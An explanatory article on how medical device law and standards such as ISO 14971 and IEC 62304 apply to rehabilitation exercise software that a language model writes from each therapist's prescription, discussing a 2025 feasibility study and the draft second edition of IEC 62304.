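# Regulating exercise software that a language model writes from each therapist's prescription

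## Exercise software and the rules for medical device software

Rehabilitation exercise software guides patients through exercises at home, and some of it uses a camera or motion sensors to monitor how they do them. Physical and occupational therapists prescribe these exercises after an injury, a stroke or an operation, or for a long-term condition such as arthritis. Until recently, programmers wrote all of this software in advance. A large language model, an AI system that produces text and computer code from written instructions, can now write a new program from a therapist's description of one patient's exercise. Software with a medical purpose can fall under medical device law. That law and its supporting technical standards developed around products that a company finishes before anyone uses them.

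### From paper sheets to exercise libraries

Physical therapists still prescribe most home exercise on paper. For *Physical Therapist and Patient Perspectives on Mobile Technology to Support Home Exercise*, Gell, Smith and Wingood (2024) questioned 18 American physical therapists who treat osteoarthritis. All 18 gave patients printouts from exercise-prescription software, 15 also wrote instructions by hand, and 14 drew pictures. None had prescribed exercises through a mobile app. The group was small and treated one condition, but *Clinician-Directed Large Language Model Software Generation for Therapeutic Interventions in Physical Rehabilitation* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2025) also describes the paper worksheet as the most common format.

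The great advantage of paper is that a therapist can write anything on it. She can cross out a step, or add that the patient should lean on the kitchen worktop. But she can't see what the patient then does at home. Fifteen of the 18 therapists tracked home exercise by asking the patient, and Gell and colleagues cite estimates of completion ranging from 39% to 58%.

Early exercise apps worked much like printed exercise sheets. Stone and Stubbs (2015), in *PhysPrac*, describe one with more than 120 exercises, each with simple pictures, a description and set numbers of sets and repetitions. The clinician picked from the collection or added custom exercises, and the app sent the patient a PDF. Libraries have since grown. The Australian Physiotherapy Association's *Exercise prescription made easier* reviews an app with over 4,000 exercises, and lists among its drawbacks that practitioners could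 not create and share their own. Many apps now provide exercises without a therapist choosing them. The 2022 review *mHealth Apps for Musculoskeletal Rehabilitation* examined 144 apps, of which 93 generated a generic exercise program automatically, 44 delivered exercises that a health professional had selected, and seven did both.

Some clinics now routinely give patients access to an exercise app as part of the appointment. In a 2024 survey of physiotherapy patients, *Patient experience and barriers of using a mHealth exercise app*, about two thirds of respondents had received access to their app at the first visit. Just over a quarter said the physiotherapist had told them that their exercises would be on it.

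Apps that monitor the patient do more than any of these. Using a phone camera or a wearable sensor, they can count repetitions, measure how far a joint moves and report back to the therapist. But the exercises are largely fixed. According to Kim and colleagues, programmers write the exercises in current products before any patient arrives. The therapist chooses the nearest match and adjusts a few settings: the side of the body, the number of repetitions, how long to hold a position and the difficulty of the task. She cannot change the instructions themselves. Kim and colleagues based this general description on ten years of published trials because commercial systems are proprietary and vary, so a particular product may well offer more.

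The rigidity probably arises because checking a new movement by camera takes new code. A therapist can film a new exercise in a few minutes, and one of the apps that Gell and colleagues showed to their participants accepts customised videos. For camera checking, an instruction such as "left arm, ten times, hold for five seconds" only requires filling in settings. But "if the jar is too heavy, slide it along the shelf instead" adds a condition and a second movement, and somebody has to program both.

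### What makes software a medical device

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, software counts as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. Medical purposes include treating disease, as well as monitoring, treating or compensating for an injury or disability.

The American test is similar. *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device*, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), defines a device as a product whose maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or a function of the body by means that are not mainly chemical. Congress has excluded some software functions from that definition. FDA may also choose not to actively regulate a low-risk product that its maker intends only for general wellness.

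The same code can therefore be a medical device when one company sells it and not when another does. An app that counts arm raises for office workers who want to keep fit probably has no medical purpose. If a company sells it to people recovering shoulder movement after a stroke, it does have a medical purpose. *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), goes further and treats two otherwise identical products as distinct devices when their intended contexts of use differ. The document is not law, but it provides a useful common vocabulary. For instance, it defines "medical device software" as any software that is itself a medical device or is part of one, which includes both an app on a patient's own phone and the code inside an infusion pump.

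Regulators use the term "intended use" for what the manufacturer says a device is for, for whom and in what setting. In the EU, the evidence for this is the label, the instructions, the sales material and the manufacturer's clinical evaluation. FDA considers a wider range of evidence. *Step 1*, a page of its online guide to digital health policy, defines intended use by the "objective intent of the persons legally responsible for labeling" and adds that a product's design or distribution can also show that intent. A disclaimer of medical use in small print would therefore not be enough to show that a product has no medical purpose.

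IMDRF recommends that a statement of intended use specify the medical purpose, the condition, the patients, the users, the setting, the software's inputs and outputs, and who should not use it. For exercise software, such a statement might cover adults with weakness in one arm who exercise at home on a program that a therapist has chosen, with camera images as the input and spoken instructions and a completion report as the outputs. The wording affects, among other things, which risks the manufacturer has to look for and what evidence will be enough.

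The manufacturer is the person or organisation legally responsible for designing the device and placing it on the market. EU law defines the manufacturer as whoever makes a device, or has it designed or made, and markets it under their own name or trademark. The manufacturer must run a risk management system, evaluate the device clinically and keep its technical documentation up to date. Therapists and patients are users. These roles are easy to tell apart with a library app, because the company writes the exercises and the therapist picks from them.

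### Hazard, harm and risk in one exercise

Device regulation distinguishes between four terms that people often confuse in everyday speech, and the international standard *Medical devices* (ISO 14971:2019) defines them. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes somebody or something to a hazard. Risk is the combination of how likely harm is to occur and how severe it would be.

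A patient with a weak shoulder might be asked to lift a cup and hold it up until the software tells her to lower it. Therapists in the study by Kim and colleagues raised a concern about this kind of instruction. If the software is slow to recognise that the patient has done what it asked, she may keep her arm up for longer than the therapist intended, and tire or strain the muscle. The hazard is the late instruction, the hazardous situation begins when the patient keeps holding up the cup while she waits for it, and the harm is the strained muscle.

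The same delay would put her in no danger if her hand were resting on a table, so an engineer has to know what the patient is doing when the fault occurs to judge the harm it could cause. A time limit on the hold would be a risk control measure, which is anything inside or outside the software that lowers a risk. The therapist's advice to lower the arm when it tires would be another.

Much of the hazard in software is of this sort. Code has no sharp edges and gives nobody an electric shock, and IMDRF directs attention instead to hazards of information, which may be wrong, late or missing. (Software that controls a machine, such as a drug pump, can of course injure people more directly.)

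The probability of harm is hard to estimate because there is no broad agreement on how to quantify the chance that software will fail. IMDRF suggests setting that chance to 1 and estimating the probability of harm from the other factors. For the cup exercise, this means assuming that the instruction will come late, then estimating how often a patient would hold on long enough to hurt herself. The manufacturer then decides whether the risk is acceptable. ISO requires it to set objective criteria for this decision but does not specify an acceptable level of risk.

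### Verification and validation

Verification means showing that software meets its specified requirements, while validation means showing that the finished product serves its intended use. A product can pass either one and fail the other.

FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) describes verification as gathering objective evidence, at each phase of development, that the output meets the requirements for that phase. The developer can do this by testing, inspecting the source code, and tracing every requirement forward to the design, the code and the test that covers it. For validation, the developer needs evidence that the specifications match what users need and that the software can fulfil them consistently. This includes checking the software in its real setting or a simulation of it.

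Suppose the specification for the cup exercise counts a hold as complete once the wrist has stayed above the elbow for five seconds. Engineers can verify the program with recorded holds, some slightly longer than five seconds and some slightly shorter, and it may classify all of them correctly. It will still be useless to a patient whose brace keeps her wrist below her elbow, or to one who exercises in a room so dim that the camera cannot track the arm. In both cases the code correctly implements a requirement that is wrong, or at least incomplete. Validation should reveal this.

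FDA also expects developers to keep design records as they work. If a developer compiles the records long afterward, the agency may doubt whether the developer has adequate control of the design process.

### The documents and the assumption they share

These ideas are spread over one body of law and four international standards, the last two from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC):

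- Device law, such as the EU regulation and the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, determines which products are medical devices and what their manufacturers must do.
- ISO 13485 covers quality management, the company-wide system under which a manufacturer designs and produces its devices.
- ISO 14971 covers risk management, from identifying hazards to monitoring whether the risk control measures work.
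- IEC 62304 covers the software life cycle, meaning the processes by which a manufacturer develops and maintains software.
- IEC 82304-1 covers the safety of standalone health software as a finished product.

The law gives the standards different degrees of force. In the EU, a device that follows a harmonised standard (one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal) is presumed to meet the legal requirements which that standard covers. FDA recognises ISO 14971 and IEC 62304 as voluntary consensus standards and encourages manufacturers to consider them. ISO 13485 has more force because the US quality rules have incorporated it by reference since 2 February 2026, according to FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, though the statute prevails wherever the two conflict.

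The draft second edition of IEC 62304 does not cover validation of the final product, even when that product consists entirely of software. Its scope, published in BSI's *Medical device software*, also excludes configuration and clinical use after release, so maintenance is the only post-release activity it covers. For product-level work, it refers readers to other standards, including IEC 82304-1. A manufacturer could therefore comply fully with IEC 62304 without having shown that its exercise app benefits patients.

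All of these documents rest on the assumption that someone decides how the software will behave and tests it before giving it to patients. Under the European Union regulation, a manufacturer may place a device on the market only if it already complies. Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer must check before commercial distribution that it has carried out its risk management plan.

Medical device software can change, but only in ways described beforehand. IMDRF counts how a device is meant to change as part of its description, including changes that a user controls and changes that apply to a single patient. In the United States, FDA can authorise a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes that the manufacturer may then make without a new submission.

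A library app can easily follow this order. For example, an exercise with three choices of side (left, right or both), 20 possible repetition counts, ten hold times and three levels of difficulty would have 1,800 versions. Therapists can select only from these versions, so the company can test them all before release, or test enough to be confident about the rest.

In the study by Kim and colleagues, a language model wrote the program only after the therapist had seen the patient and described an exercise in ordinary language. The program's instructions, and the code that decided from sensor data whether the patient had completed each one, did not exist when the developers finished building the system. If a company put such a system on the market, it is unclear what exactly it would have tested and released.

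## The study in which therapists' prescriptions became running software

In November 2025, Kim and colleagues, a team of engineers and clinicians at three Californian universities, reported on a system that writes exercise software from a therapist's description. Twenty therapists used it to prescribe exercises for one simulated patient. The team believes this was the first prospective test of the idea in any field of healthcare. As a feasibility study, it can show whether the system runs and what therapists think of it, but not whether patients recover better.

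### From a prescription to a running program

One exercise in the study trains forearm rotation, the movement that turns the palm up and down. The team's worksheet asks the patient to sit with her right hand on a table and turn the palm down, then up, then down again. She then picks up a scoop and repeats the rotation while holding it. Therapist 20 added the line "Hold each position for 3 seconds" to her version of the worksheet.

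The whole description that a therapist writes for one patient, in ordinary language, is the prescription. To turn it into software, Kim and colleagues gave it to a language model along with a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that stays the same from one prescription to the next. The prompt had four parts:

- documentation of the programming language that the model had to use
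- a library of functions that a program could call, for example to play speech, read the motion sensors or estimate the position of the patient's body from camera images
- a coding guideline, under which every program gives an instruction, monitors the movement, records the result and goes on to the next instruction
- example programs, each paired with the prescription it carries out

The language model and these four parts make up the generator, and the software it writes from one prescription is a generated program. The prompt also required the model to keep the therapist's instructions word for word, apart from small edits such as replacing an unclear "this" with the name of the object.

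The programs were in Scenic, a programming language for modelling physical scenes and events, although the team says other languages would work too. To choose a language model, the team compared four in April 2025: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta. Each wrote code for the same 14 instructions, and the team checked the results by hand. They chose Grok because it wrote correct monitoring code for all 14.

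The generated programs ran on a Meta Quest 3, a headset with cameras, motion sensors and speakers. Each program played an instruction and waited until the sensor data showed that the patient had completed it, or until a time limit ran out, before playing the next. At the end, the therapist received a report that listed each instruction as complete or incomplete.

A program's monitoring logic determines from sensor data whether the patient has completed an instruction. For Therapist 20's extra line, this logic is much harder to write than the code that plays the sentence through a speaker, which takes one function call. To monitor the hold, the program needs rules for how far the forearm has to turn before the palm counts as facing up, when the three seconds begin, and what happens if the hand wobbles after two. The therapist's sentence doesn't specify any of these rules. If she were in the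 room, she would judge the hold by eye.

Kim and colleagues describe the model as only a translator, with no part in clinical decisions. That description is fair for the words the patient hears, but less so for the monitoring logic, where the model has to fill in details the therapist never gave. Some of those details affect how long the patient holds her arm in position.

### How the study worked

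The therapists all held US licences in physical or occupational therapy and had practised for at least two years. Each took part for one hour. The team used a standardized patient, a person who portrays the same condition in the same way for every clinician, because nobody had yet studied whether software of this kind is safe.

The patient had weakness in the right arm and hand. They could move the arm against gravity but not against added resistance, and a hinged brace kept the elbow between 80 and 120 degrees. Sight, hearing, sensation and thinking were normal.

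Each therapist read a short case description, met the patient by video call and then prescribed two exercises. The team had prepared ten exercise goals, such as forearm rotation, stacking cubes and taking coins out of a wallet, and randomly assigned two to each therapist, so that four therapists worked on each goal. Each therapist edited a ready-made worksheet for one goal and started from scratch for the other. The paper's list of author contributions includes a workflow that recorded sessions and used language models to turn them into worksheets, so a model may have helped to word some of the prescriptions. The therapists produced 40 prescriptions containing 398 instructions, about ten each.

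Before the exercise began, the therapist marked which instructions the patient should complete and which she should leave incomplete, so that the monitoring could be tested. If the patient had completed every instruction, a program that always reported success would have scored 100% without monitoring anything. Because 36.3% of the instructions were marked to be left incomplete, such a program would have been right only about 64% of the time.

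This design is sensible, but it may make the software look slightly better than it is. Someone who fails on purpose might fail quite obviously, whereas a patient with a weak arm may almost complete the movement.

### Delivering an instruction and monitoring it

The programs delivered 397 of the 398 instructions correctly and completely. The one error was an unnecessary repetition, which posed no safety risk. No program gave the patient an instruction the therapist hadn't written, and none had a syntax error. This result is good but perhaps not surprising, since the model was prompted to copy the therapist's text.

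Monitoring was less reliable. The programs classified 352 of the 398 instructions correctly, an accuracy of 88.4% (95% confidence interval 84.3% to 91.5%). They correctly classified 88.6% of completed movements (sensitivity) and 87.5% of incomplete movements (specificity). The 46 errors average slightly more than one per program.

In 10 of the 398 instructions, the error came from monitoring logic that checked for a condition the therapist had not prescribed, a kind of made-up output that researchers call hallucination. A program for forearm rotation might, for instance, require the elbow to stay on the table although the therapist had not mentioned the elbow. The patient would then hear the right instruction, follow it correctly and still be reported as having failed. Most of the other errors came from the computer vision models, which misread the patient's movements in the camera images.

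The comparison of 14 instructions could easily have missed the invented conditions. Ten in 398 is about one in 40, and if errors are independent, a model with that error rate has roughly a 70% chance of making none in 14 instructions.

Language models have become much better at writing code since April 2025, so a current model would probably invent fewer conditions, but invented conditions caused only the smaller group of errors. The vision errors would remain until the vision models improved, and hand-written exercise software would presumably make many of the same errors if it used the same vision models. The study didn't test this because it didn't include a conventional product for comparison. Kim and colleagues suggest that conventional products may monitor more reliably, since engineers inspect and test the code before patients use it.

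Nobody inspected the generated code before it ran. The therapists had to mark the list of instructions beforehand, so they could in principle have noticed a missing or altered step. The list would not have revealed an invented condition in the monitoring logic. The researchers found the ten invented conditions by checking the programs by hand.

### Pacing and the therapists' view of safety

Because a program waits for the patient to finish a movement before it moves on, monitoring errors also disturb the timing. The next instruction comes late if the software misses a movement, as in the cup exercise, and early if it wrongly accepts a movement as complete.

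The therapists judged the pacing adequate for 369 of the 398 instructions. The other 29 are fewer than the 46 monitoring errors, so some of those errors apparently made little difference to the timing.

Eighteen of the 20 therapists agreed that exercising with the software carried no greater risk of injury than exercising from a paper worksheet. The other two worried about the pause before the next instruction, which varied from 1 to 20 seconds.

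This opinion is encouraging, but the therapists formed it within an hour by watching one person with a simulated weakness. The comparison with paper is also not simple, because a patient using a worksheet moves on when she is ready, while the software can keep her waiting with her arm in the air.

All 20 therapists found it easy to create software this way, and 15 said they would be willing to adopt it in their own practice. Several liked being able to keep talking to the patient while the system prepared the home program. One said no ready-made handouts existed for much of the therapy she provides.

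The therapists who hesitated mostly had doubts about the monitoring. One didn't know how far to trust reports on a patient exercising unobserved at home. Others wanted to know more than whether the patient had completed an instruction. A stroke patient, for example, may reach a cup by leaning her whole body forward instead of straightening her elbow, and a report marked only "complete" doesn't show this. If one instruction contained several tasks, a failure didn't show which task had gone wrong. Some therapists also wanted finer control over the pacing.

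Kim and colleagues conclude that software developers and clinicians have to work on the system prompt together, over several rounds. The therapist can write a prescription without knowing how to program, but a programmer still has to build the generator.

### What the "45% increase" measures

The study's main claim for the new approach is a 45% increase in the share of personalized prescriptions that software can carry out. The generator turned all 40 prescriptions into running programs, whereas the team judged that conventional software could have handled 22 of them, or 55%. That is an increase of 45 percentage points, or 82% in relative terms.

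The researchers built a stand-in for a conventional product instead of having therapists use one. It consisted of the researchers' own ten worksheets, whose wording they treated as fixed, and the few settings that conventional products let a therapist adjust. After the therapists had finished, the researchers checked whether each prescription would fit the stand-in. A commercial library with many more than ten exercises might well contain closer matches, so 55% could be too low for a real product.

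The 18 prescriptions that didn't fit give a better idea than the percentage of what the therapists wanted. Fifteen changed the procedure itself, for example by having the patient move cubes to set places when the worksheet only asked her to reach for them. Six used different equipment, such as a rubber band around the fingers to add resistance. Six contained a condition: one told the patient to move the container closer with her left arm if the tongs were too heavy to bring to it. Four offered another way of making a movement, and three added practice of a component movement, such as squeezing the tongs before using them. (Some prescriptions did several of these things.)

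Therapist 20's forearm exercise is among the 18. The researchers counted its three-second hold as a change of procedure because their worksheet had no hold in it, yet hold time was a setting that therapists could adjust in their stand-in. If they had treated the hold as a setting, the conventional approach would have handled 23 prescriptions, or 57.5%. The difference is small, but other prescriptions may have needed similar judgement calls, and the researchers making those calls had also built the system.

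The 100% figure means that the generator produced a program for every prescription, but it doesn't measure whether the program could monitor everything in the prescription. Therapist 3, for example, also prescribed forearm rotation and added "Stop if there is any pain." A program can play that sentence to the patient, but cameras and motion sensors don't detect pain, so she has to notice it and stop by herself, as she would with a paper worksheet.

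### Related work in 2026

Kim and colleagues released the system prompt, the prescriptions, the generated programs and the code that runs them on the headset. Other researchers can therefore read the monitoring logic or give the same prescriptions to a newer model. The results come from one patient profile, one headset and a model from early 2025, and the team calls for larger trials with real patients.

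A proposal from Google, *Agentic AI for Personalized Physiotherapy* (Dharmaratnakar, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2026), is more cautious. It also starts with a clinical note in ordinary language, but its language model fills in a short structured record instead of writing a program. For example, from a note that limits a patient with a torn rotator cuff to 90 degrees when raising her arm sideways, the model extracts the joint (shoulder), the direction (abduction) and the maximum angle (90). Code that is the same for every patient then compares this maximum with the angle the camera measures and tells her to raise or lower her arm. Another model makes a video of a figure doing the exercise within her limits.

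According to Dharmaratnakar and colleagues, the fixed rules prevent a hallucination from overriding a safety limit. This holds only if the model has extracted the limit correctly. If it wrote 120 where the note had 90, the rules would enforce 120. The researchers estimate the accuracy of this extraction at 96.5%, but neither therapists nor patients have tried the system.

Fixed rules can be wrong as well. The published procedure uses the maximum angle as the target. With a limit of 90 degrees, it tells a patient at 80 degrees to raise her arm higher and warns her only after she passes 95. A table in the same paper has different rules, which would have the software praise her at 80 degrees. An engineer who noticed the conflict could correct it once for all patients, before anyone used the software. When a model writes new monitoring logic for each prescription, a similar mistake might occur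 in only one patient's program.

Because its rules are fixed, the system can handle only the kinds of limit that its designers provided for, such as an angle or a speed. An instruction to use the other arm if the tongs are too heavy would need a new entry in the record and new code to act on it.

Clinicians have also begun to write software with language models. *Vibe coding for clinicians* (Ong, Livingstone and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways of doing this and gives the example of a calendar for eye drops after cataract surgery. Staff enter which eye was operated on, the date and whether the patient has diabetes, and the tool works out a daily schedule. The program is the same for every patient, so its makers can test it before the first patient receives a schedule. Ong and colleagues sort such tools into three tiers by risk and put patient-facing ones in the highest, which requires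 formal validation and institutional review before real use. They expect medical device rules to apply to most tools in that tier.

Evidence from patients is scarce across the field. Cha (2026), in *Generative AI and Large Language Models in Rehabilitation*, reviewed 42 studies from a search that ran to 24 July 2026. Most tested a model's answers to clinical questions or invented cases, and only one, a single-case report, measured an outcome in a patient. Cha sorted the studies into six areas of use, none of which is software generated from a therapist's prescription. However, the review excluded preprints and conference papers, so it would have missed any system described only in those.

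## What IEC 62304 requires: safety classes, release and change control

To sell a system like the one in the Californian study, a company would have to show how it develops, tests, releases and changes its software. Manufacturers usually do this by following IEC 62304, which governs these processes and requires more work when a software failure could cause more serious harm.

### The text in force

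IEC published the standard in 2006 and amended it in 2015. The combined text, Edition 1.1, describes five processes: development, maintenance, risk management, problem resolution and configuration management (tracking the exact version of every part of the software). A manufacturer complies if it carries out every task that applies to the safety class of its software. An auditor checks this by inspecting the documents and assessing the processes. The manufacturer can choose its own format for the documents and organise development as it likes, so a team that works in short cycles can comply as well as one that finishes each stage before starting the next.

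IEC 62304 applies to software that runs directly on a processor and to software that another program executes, such as an interpreted script. It applies however the code reaches the device, so a manufacturer can't avoid it by sending out short scripts instead of a compiled app.

### How a manufacturer chooses a safety class

Amendment 1 sets out the choice of class as a decision tree, which comes down to three questions:

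1. Can the software contribute to a hazardous situation? If it can't, it is class A.
2. If it can, is the risk acceptable once the manufacturer has counted the risk control measures outside the software? If so, the software is still class A.
3. If the risk is unacceptable, how severe could the harm be? Software that could cause a non-serious injury is class B, and software that could cause death or serious injury is class C.

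An injury is serious if it threatens life, permanently impairs the body, or needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent permanent impairment. A torn tendon that needs surgery to prevent lasting weakness is serious, but a strain that heals by itself is not. Until the manufacturer chooses a class, it must follow the rules for class C.

When working through the questions, the manufacturer must assume that the software will fail, as in IMDRF's method for estimating risk. Suppose the software in a drug pump could run the motor too fast. However thoroughly the manufacturer has tested the software, it must assume that the motor does run too fast and consider what happens to the patient. If a mechanical valve keeps the flow at a harmless rate whatever the software does, the remaining risk is probably acceptable and the software is class A. Without the valve, an overdose could kill the patient,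 so the software is class C. Adding a speed limit to the same software doesn't lower the class, because the fault that speeds up the motor might also disable the limit.

Companies tend to overlook that this assumption serves only to determine the safety class, according to the Johner Institute, a German consultancy for medical device manufacturers.

The measures outside the software can be hardware, an independent software system, a healthcare procedure or anything else that makes the software less likely to contribute to a hazardous situation. A nurse checking the pump's dose before starting it could count. So could a therapist supervising an exercise, if the manufacturer can show that the supervision works. If the software is classified as B or C, the manufacturer may add such a measure or redesign the system around the software, and then classify it again.

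If the new measure is itself software, the manufacturer must class it by the risk it controls. A second program that stops the pump when the flow is too high can also fail, and the patient would then suffer the overdose that the program should have prevented. Moving a safety function into separate software may lower the class of the original program, but the stricter requirements still apply to the safety function.

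The 2015 amendment broadened the credit for measures outside the software by introducing a "risk-based approach". In Jama Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2*, Christian Kaestner, a member of the team drafting the next edition, says the aim was to stop manufacturers from consistently ending up in class C, though he adds that whether it worked is debatable.

The Johner Institute calls one question in the decision tree, whether failure of the software results in unacceptable risk, almost absurd because it would make all software class A. This is presumably because nobody may sell a device with an unacceptable risk, so the literal answer for any product on the market is "no". The text of the clause avoids this problem because it counts only risk control measures outside the software.

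### What each class adds

Every manufacturer has to plan the development, write down the software's requirements and test the complete software against them. The safety classes differ mainly in the work they require between writing the requirements and the final test.

| Activity | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | No design documents | An architecture and a division into units | As class B, plus a detailed design for each unit and interface |
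| Unit verification | None | Methods and acceptance criteria for checking the units | As class B, plus further criteria, such as fault handling and the starting values of variables |
| Integration testing | None | Tests of the units working together, with records | As class B |
| Release | Complete verification, a list of known faults, a version record and an archived copy | As class A, plus an evaluation of the known faults, a record of how the software was built, and completion of all planned tasks | As class B |

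A team developing class A software can go from requirements to code to a test of the whole system without writing a design document. The system test has been required for class A only since 2015, when Amendment 1 extended it from classes B and C. The record of each test must include the procedure and expected result, whether the software passed, any faults, the version and equipment, the test tools, the date, and who was responsible, so that somebody else should be able to repeat the test.

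Detailed design is the main addition in class C. The Johner Institute objects that the requirement makes little sense, because a design divides something into parts and a unit is by definition a part that the manufacturer doesn't divide further. This reading seems too strict, because the clause requires only enough detail for someone to write the unit correctly, and a description of its calculation would often be sufficient.

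The amendment also requires manufacturers of class B and C software to identify the kinds of defect that their programming technology tends to introduce, and to document evidence that these do not contribute to unacceptable risk. With a conventional language, one such defect might be using a variable before giving it a value. With a language model, the list would presumably have to include invented conditions like the ten that the Californian researchers found in their programs.

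In IEC 62304, a release is a particular version of the software that the manufacturer makes available for use in the complete device. Before releasing a version, the manufacturer must finish all planned verification and evaluate the results. It may release software with known faults if it documents them and, in classes B and C, shows that they don't create an unacceptable risk. Validation and final release of the medical device come afterwards and lie outside the standard.

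### Dividing software into parts

A software system is the whole collection of code that performs a function or set of functions. A software item is any identifiable part of that system. A unit is an item that the manufacturer has chosen not to divide further, so it could be a ten-line calculation or a module of several thousand lines. The definition of an item includes control data as well as code, so a settings file that determines how a program behaves may itself be a software item.

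Each item has the same class as the system it belongs to, unless the manufacturer documents a reason for giving it a different one. To give an item a lower class, the manufacturer has to explain how it keeps the items apart. In the drug pump, the code that calculates the dose might be class C, while the code that draws a chart of past doses could be class A. But if the two share memory, a fault in the chart code could overwrite the dose. Amendment 1 gives the example of running items on different processors that share no resources, and allows other methods if the software's design makes them effective.

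Dividing the software into items can save a lot of work, because only the items in the higher class need the stricter tasks. If the manufacturer handles several items as a group, it must apply the requirements of the highest class among them, unless it documents in the risk management file a reason for using a lower class.

### Components that the manufacturer did not develop

Most devices contain some software that the manufacturer took from elsewhere, such as an operating system or an image-processing library. The standard calls this SOUP ("software of unknown provenance"). In Edition 1.1, the term covers generally available software that wasn't developed for the medical device, and software developed earlier without adequate records of the development process. In an exercise app, a ready-made vision model that estimates the position of the patient's body would be SOUP. The complete software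 system can never be SOUP, so a manufacturer can't use the label to excuse missing records for its whole product.

In every class, the manufacturer must record the name, maker and exact version of each SOUP component, and plan how to handle updates, fixes and components that their makers no longer support. In classes B and C, it must also specify what each component must do and how well, and what hardware and software the component needs to run properly. If a component's failure could contribute to a hazardous situation, the manufacturer must check the supplier's published list of known faults in that version for any that matter in the device.

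These duties don't require the manufacturer to reconstruct how the component was made. They are reasonable for a library with a version number and a public list of faults, but harder to apply to an online service whose supplier can change its behaviour without notice. A list of known faults is also less useful for a trained model than for ordinary code, because a model can give a wrong answer to one input without a defect that anyone could describe and fix. A manufacturer that used another company's language model over the internet could have both problems.

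### How released software may change

The standard treats maintenance as equally important to development because, according to the introduction to Edition 1.1, many incidents with devices in use are related to service or maintenance, including inappropriate updates and upgrades. A manufacturer that changes released software must therefore repeat most of the development work.

Suppose a company sells a conventional app with the cup exercise, and a therapist complains that its wrist-above-elbow rule never counts the holds of a patient in a brace. The company records the complaint as a problem report, investigates the cause and assesses whether the problem affects safety. It may reject the report if it finds a misunderstanding or an insignificant event. If it decides to act, it writes a change request that specifies the change, for example to judge a hold by the angle of the elbow instead of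 the height of the wrist.

The company then analyses how the request would affect safety. It has to consider whether the new rule could cause a hazardous situation that the old one didn't and, in classes B and C, whether it could interfere with an existing risk control measure. For example, the camera might need longer to recognise the angle of an elbow than the height of a wrist, so patients would keep their arms up for longer. If the app has a time limit on holds, the company has to make sure the limit still works with the new rule. It must also consider the effects on its other released software and any systems connected to the app.

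Someone must then approve the request before the developers change the released code. The standard lets the manufacturer decide who approves it. Any part of the software under configuration control may change only in response to an approved request, so a developer who notices an obvious mistake can't correct it in the released product without approval.

The developers implement the change as requested and repeat any development work it affects. For the elbow rule, they would revise the requirement, the code that depends on it, and possibly the architecture. They also have to check whether the safety class is still right. A change that looks small could move software from class A to class B if it removes the reason for the lower class.

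The team then verifies the change by testing the new rule and repeating any earlier test whose result is no longer valid. It also needs regression testing, which determines whether a change has broken something that used to work or introduced new defects. Here the team could replay recordings of patients without a brace to check that the app still counts their holds correctly.

The company must keep records that link the problem report, the change request and the approval. An auditor comparing two versions of the app can use them to find out why the rule for holds changed and who approved the change. The company then releases the new version under the same conditions as the first, with verification complete and remaining faults documented.

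A minor correction needs fewer tests than a major one, but it still needs a request, an approval, a verification record and a release. A company that updates its app a few times a year can manage this, but the burden would be much heavier for a company whose software wrote new code for every patient, if each new program counted as a change.

### What the draft second edition would change

IEC is preparing a second edition that would replace the three classes with two software process rigor levels. Level I roughly corresponds to class A, and level II to classes B and C, according to *What to expect in the next revision of IEC 62304*, Kaestner and Furlong's slides for a software vendor's webinar. Software would qualify for level I if it is very unlikely to contribute to harm, or if the harm would be negligible. Risk control measures outside the software would still count in deciding the level.

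The two levels may not be much simpler in practice. Manufacturers of class B software would have to meet requirements closer to those for class C. The Johner Institute reports that the German standards committee has discussed whether a manufacturer could bring back the old classes B and C within level II by describing them in its development plan.

The criteria for level I are also unsettled. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) describes a stricter version from IEC's design specification, the short document that guides the drafting. In that version, software qualifies for level I only if a preliminary risk analysis finds that it cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, and any software that implements a risk control measure belongs in level II. An app that could cause at most a negligible injury would be in level I under the slides' criteria but in level II under the specification's.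 According to the slides, the criteria changed in the first committee draft and the wording may change again.

The draft would also soften the assumption that software always fails. Kaestner and Furlong distinguish between a defect, which is a mistake in the code, and a failure, which happens when the mistake shows itself in use. The manufacturer would have to assume that defects exist but could argue that failures are less than certain. The probability of harm is then

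P(harm) = P1 × P2,

where P1 is the probability that a defect leads to a failure and P2 is the probability that the failure leads to harm. Suppose a defect shows itself in one session out of 100, and one in 50 of these failures injures the patient. The probability of injury is then one in 5,000 sessions. Under the current edition, the manufacturer has to set P1 to 1 when it chooses the class, which gives one in 50. If it can't quantify P1, the draft would have it assume the highest probability level, so the result would often be the same as now.

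Some requirements would increase. Kaestner and Furlong expect both levels to need an architecture, a description of the verification methods and a record of how independent the verifiers are. Level II would also need a source code review. Kaestner also said in the Jama Software webinar that manufacturers would have to control every item they need to recreate the software, such as the compiler, the test tools or the source code. For software written by a language model, these items could arguably include the model and its prompt.

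The scope would grow from medical device software to health software, which includes products for managing a person's health that are not medical devices. The text published by BSI explicitly includes health software with artificial intelligence and software that runs in the cloud. It also covers software run by an interpreter, as the 2015 amendment already did.

The draft excludes configuration and clinical use after release from its scope, which matters for software written after the therapist has seen the patient. Configuration here means setting up a finished product, not the version tracking described above. The draft also excludes validation of the software tools manufacturers use to design devices. It gives computer-aided design programs as an example, and a language model that writes code for engineers might well be another.

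For AI, the draft excludes data quality and the validation of "emergent characteristics or functionality". The scope doesn't define this phrase, but it presumably means behaviour that a model acquires in training and that nobody specified. Manufacturers would have to use other standards and technical sources for this. An earlier draft, IEC's *Health software* (2021), had the same exclusion in almost the same words, so the exclusion is probably deliberate and lasting.

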